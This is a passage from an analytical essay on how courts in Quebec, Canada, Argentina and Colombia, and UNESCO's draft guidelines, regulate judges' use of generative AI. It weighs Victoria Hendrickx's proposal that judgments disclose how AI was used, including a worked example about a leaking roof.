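Shniger also thinks the rule on summaries is unworkable. AI may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Suppose a witness says in the morning that he saw the car at nine, and in the afternoon that it was after ten. A summary may include both statements but is not allowed to point out that they conflict, although finding inconsistencies is one of the things AI does best. A summary must also leave something out, and leaving out the afternoon statement amounts to a judgment about relevance. The judge will notice the omission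 only if she goes back to the recording, as the guidelines require, but then the summary saves her little time.

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council issued looser national guidelines, which also cover judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal because the federal government appoints them. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, explains that the Council lets judges use AI to look for inconsistencies in evidence, find the usual range of sentences or damages, and translate preliminary reasons, as long as they verify the results independently. A judge in Montreal who has AI translate a draft judgment could therefore follow the national guidelines but breach the provincial ones. Both sets forbid judges to let AI settle questions of law or fact. The Council adds that a judge's individual use "generally does not require disclosure",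 but it asks courts to be transparent about the systems they install.

The Quebec guidelines also address only judges, but law clerks and other staff often prepare drafts. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* found only three courts with rules on how clerks may use AI. A judge who never uses a chatbot could still sign reasons that a clerk got from one. She would be responsible for any mistake, but the parties still would not have her own reasoning.

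### Payment orders in Río Negro

The best argument for letting AI help with drafting is that it might improve the reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that generative AI could help officials write decisions that are better justified and easier to understand than their unaided work. It also warns that a lazy decision-maker might let the AI make the decision. Río Negro's courts had the simpler aim of saving time on routine cases.

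In the first half of 2026, the administrative courts of Argentina's Río Negro province prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI, or 79%, up from 56% a year earlier. According to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026), the judiciary's computer department built the system to collect unpaid taxes, and several towns also use it for matters such as traffic fines and noise. The system checks the defendant's details and the amount claimed, confirms that there are no bankruptcy or inheritance proceedings, and drafts a ruling for the judge to sign. It takes about three minutes per file, compared with about an hour when staff did the work.

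These are mostly payment orders, which a court issues based on the creditor's documents before hearing from the debtor, who can then object. The courts issued 3,791 such orders and only 87 final judgments in the same period, so the 79% isn't evidence that AI drafts rulings in contested cases. The checks also look more like comparing records than legal reasoning. If the system only fills in a template, it might not count as generative AI under the Quebec guidelines.

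A debtor needs to know which tax he supposedly owes, for which year and how much, so that he can show a receipt or prove that the authorities have the wrong person. An explanation of this system is of little use to him. The procedure allows the order to be brief until somebody disputes the claim, on the assumption that reasons matter mainly then. That is sensible for an undisputed debt, but it depends on the order reaching the debtor. Someone who has moved house and never receives it loses the chance to object.

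The other safeguard is the judge, who decides the case and signs the order. But 3,461 rulings in six months is about 28 every working day across the province. BarilocheOpina does not report how often judges reject or correct a draft. A rate of one in a hundred would show that someone is reading the drafts, but a rate of zero could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that nobody checks them. The courts could publish this rate without revealing anything about a judge's deliberations.

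### What Colombia and UNESCO ask judges to reveal

Colombia's Constitutional Court chose to require disclosure rather than ban assisted drafting. Its ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned the judge who had printed his exchange with ChatGPT in a case about an autistic boy's therapy. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. Judges who use it must disclose that they did, to what extent, and where its results appear in the decision. They must also explain why the tool was suitable and necessary, and how they verified its output.

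UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), a draft for consultation, go further. Victoria Hendrickx, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, considers them the most concrete of the many recent guidelines for courts. According to her summary, judges should say when they use AI and how this may affect the people in the case. They should also explain how the system works, how it was trained, what went into it, and how far its output informed the decision. Judges who use generative AI should mark the passages it produced, for example with quotation marks.

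Both sets of rules assume that reasons matter because the parties can dispute them, and that it helps to know where a reason came from. Knowing the source often does help. For example, if a judgment cites forty earlier rulings and the judge marks two paragraphs, containing five of the citations, as written by a chatbot, a lawyer with limited time knows which five to check first. The source matters less when the reason is easy to check anyway. If a court has miscounted the days before a deadline, the losing side can recount them without knowing who made the mistake.

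### Hendrickx's proposal to widen the duty to give reasons

Hendrickx argues that disclosing the use of AI could become part of a judge's duty to give reasons, so that a judgment without it would be incompletely reasoned. She starts from the fact that neither the formal duty under Article 6 nor the rights to an explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act clearly oblige a judge to tell the parties how AI was used.

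The judge would add two kinds of reasons. The first kind, "pragmatic" reasons, describes how she used the system. She would name the tool and its version, say why she chose it, and mention its known weaknesses. She would say whether she used it to find the applicable law, establish the facts, assess the dispute, decide the case, or write up the decision. She would also disclose her prompts, the passages that rely on the output, the checks she made, any training she has had, and whether the tool changed her first view of the case.

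"Technical" reasons describe the system itself. At a minimum, the judge would explain in general terms how it works, for instance what its makers designed it for, what data they trained it on and how well it performs. Where necessary, she would also explain why it produced this output. Hendrickx wants the explanation to include the main design choices and who is responsible for the system.

She says she is not asking for judicial candour, which would require judges to reveal their true motives. But asking judges to say whether a chatbot changed their minds, as one item on her list does, comes close to it, because they have to describe how they reached their decisions. Nobody can check the answers they give.

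### One paragraph with the added reasons

An invented case shows what the two kinds of reasons would add. A homeowner refuses to pay a builder the last $8,000 for a flat roof that leaked. The judge writes:

> The builder says a storm damaged the roof. I do not accept this, because the inspector also found loose seams on the sheltered side, where the storm could have done little harm. Poor work caused the leak, and the homeowner does not have to pay.

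This paragraph answers the builder's main argument and would probably satisfy the European minimum. Under Hendrickx's proposal, the judge would also have to describe how she used a chatbot.

| What the judge adds | Kind of reason | What the builder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| She used a chatbot to search the inspector's 90-page report while establishing the facts | Pragmatic | Search the report for passages it missed |
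| Her prompt was "Find evidence of loose seams" | Pragmatic | Object that she looked only for evidence against him |
| She had believed him until she saw a photograph the chatbot found | Pragmatic | Concentrate his appeal on the photograph |
| She checked the photograph and the pages around it | Pragmatic | Point out that she did not check the pages on storm damage |
| The chatbot is a language model trained on public and licensed text | Technical | Nothing |
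| In its maker's tests, it found 95% of the relevant passages | Technical | Argue that it may have missed something, but not what |

The prompt is the most valuable item because it reveals a one-sided search. The builder could not have detected this from the original paragraph, since the reason about the sheltered side is good. He still has to find something in the report that supports him. If there is nothing, the one-sided prompt did him no harm and an appeal court should uphold the judgment.

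The Quebec guidelines might well allow this search, because the judge looked for information in a single document and checked the result. She would need to remove identifying details from the report first. The builder would then never learn about the prompt, although it influenced which facts she considered.

The technical reasons are nearly useless to the builder. The error rate could help a court decide whether to let judges use the chatbot, but he is not involved in that decision.

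### Testing the drawbacks

Hendrickx herself doubts that the wider duty would work, and leaves open whether courts should adopt it. One practical objection is that judges use AI to save time, and writing a long account of how they used it could take up the time they saved. Judging by the figures from Río Negro, this depends on the kind of system. Saving 57 minutes on each of 3,461 rulings comes to about 3,300 hours in half a year. An explanation would take about 290 hours in total if staff spent five minutes on each ruling, and almost no time if the template included a standard sentence. The objection is stronger for a judge who asks a chatbot a dozen different questions in one case and has to describe each use separately.

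Information that litigants cannot use is a more serious problem. Hendrickx cites research in which people who received too much information overlooked important details or stopped reading. She asks whether an 80-page judgment is better than a 20-page one. Most judges also lack the training to explain a language model, so they would have to copy the maker's description into the judgment and sign a text they cannot verify. Hendrickx worries that responsibility for the system would then shift from the company to the judge.

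Most of this difficulty goes away if the court publishes the technical information once for each system and the judgment includes only what is specific to the case. The Canadian Judicial Council already expects courts to be transparent about the systems they install. Hendrickx discusses a similar alternative, proposed by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, in which institutions keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to using it, for reviewers to examine when needed. The builder would not have to read those records, but his lawyer could ask for the prompt.

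She also notes that explanations may not make judges more careful. In one study she cites, people assessing an AI-written summary trusted the AI instead of working through the explanation. This counts against relying on technical reasons to protect a judge from error. It counts less against pragmatic reasons, because a judge who has to write down what she checked will be uncomfortable if she has checked nothing.

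The effect on judges' freedom is harder to assess. Hendrickx cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that having to document every reason can restrict judges, who need some flexibility as society changes. She also cites the English judge Lord Mansfield, who advised giving no reasons for a judgment because the judgment will probably be right but the reasons will certainly be wrong. Chubut's highest court raised a related concern when it treated a judge's choice of tools as part of her secret deliberation.

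The items on Hendrickx's list intrude on deliberation to different degrees. Naming the tool, marking the passages it wrote and listing the checks reveal little about what the judge was thinking. Her prompts may reveal more, especially on a panel where the judges disagreed, and saying whether the chatbot changed her mind would directly reveal part of her deliberation. A court could require the first three disclosures in every judgment and let an appeal court ask for the prompts only when a party points to a possible error. This would make things harder for the builder, who would need to find the neglected pages on storm damage before he could see the prompt that explains why they were neglected.

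A disclosure duty may also encourage judges to hide their use of AI. Hendrickx expects stricter duties to lead to more appeals about inadequate reasons, as in Brazil and Mexico, so an honest judge takes a risk. Suppose that a judge who discloses has a 20% chance of facing an appeal on that ground, and that a judge who hides it has a 2% chance of discovery. Hiding is the easier choice unless

cost of discovery > (0.20 ÷ 0.02) × cost of an appeal = 10 × cost of an appeal

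The real rates are unknown, but discovery seems to depend on luck. In Esquel, it depended on a line that the judge had failed to delete.

A ban creates the same temptation to hide AI use, and probably a stronger one. A Quebec judge who disclosed that a chatbot had drafted a paragraph would be admitting that she ignored her own court's guidelines, and no rule requires her to disclose it.

Courts could make it less risky for judges to disclose AI use by deciding that disclosure alone is never a ground of appeal, so that the losing side must show an error or some harm. They could also make AI use harder to hide by giving judges a tool that records when it is used. The record would cover only that tool, and a judge could still use a commercial chatbot on her own phone.
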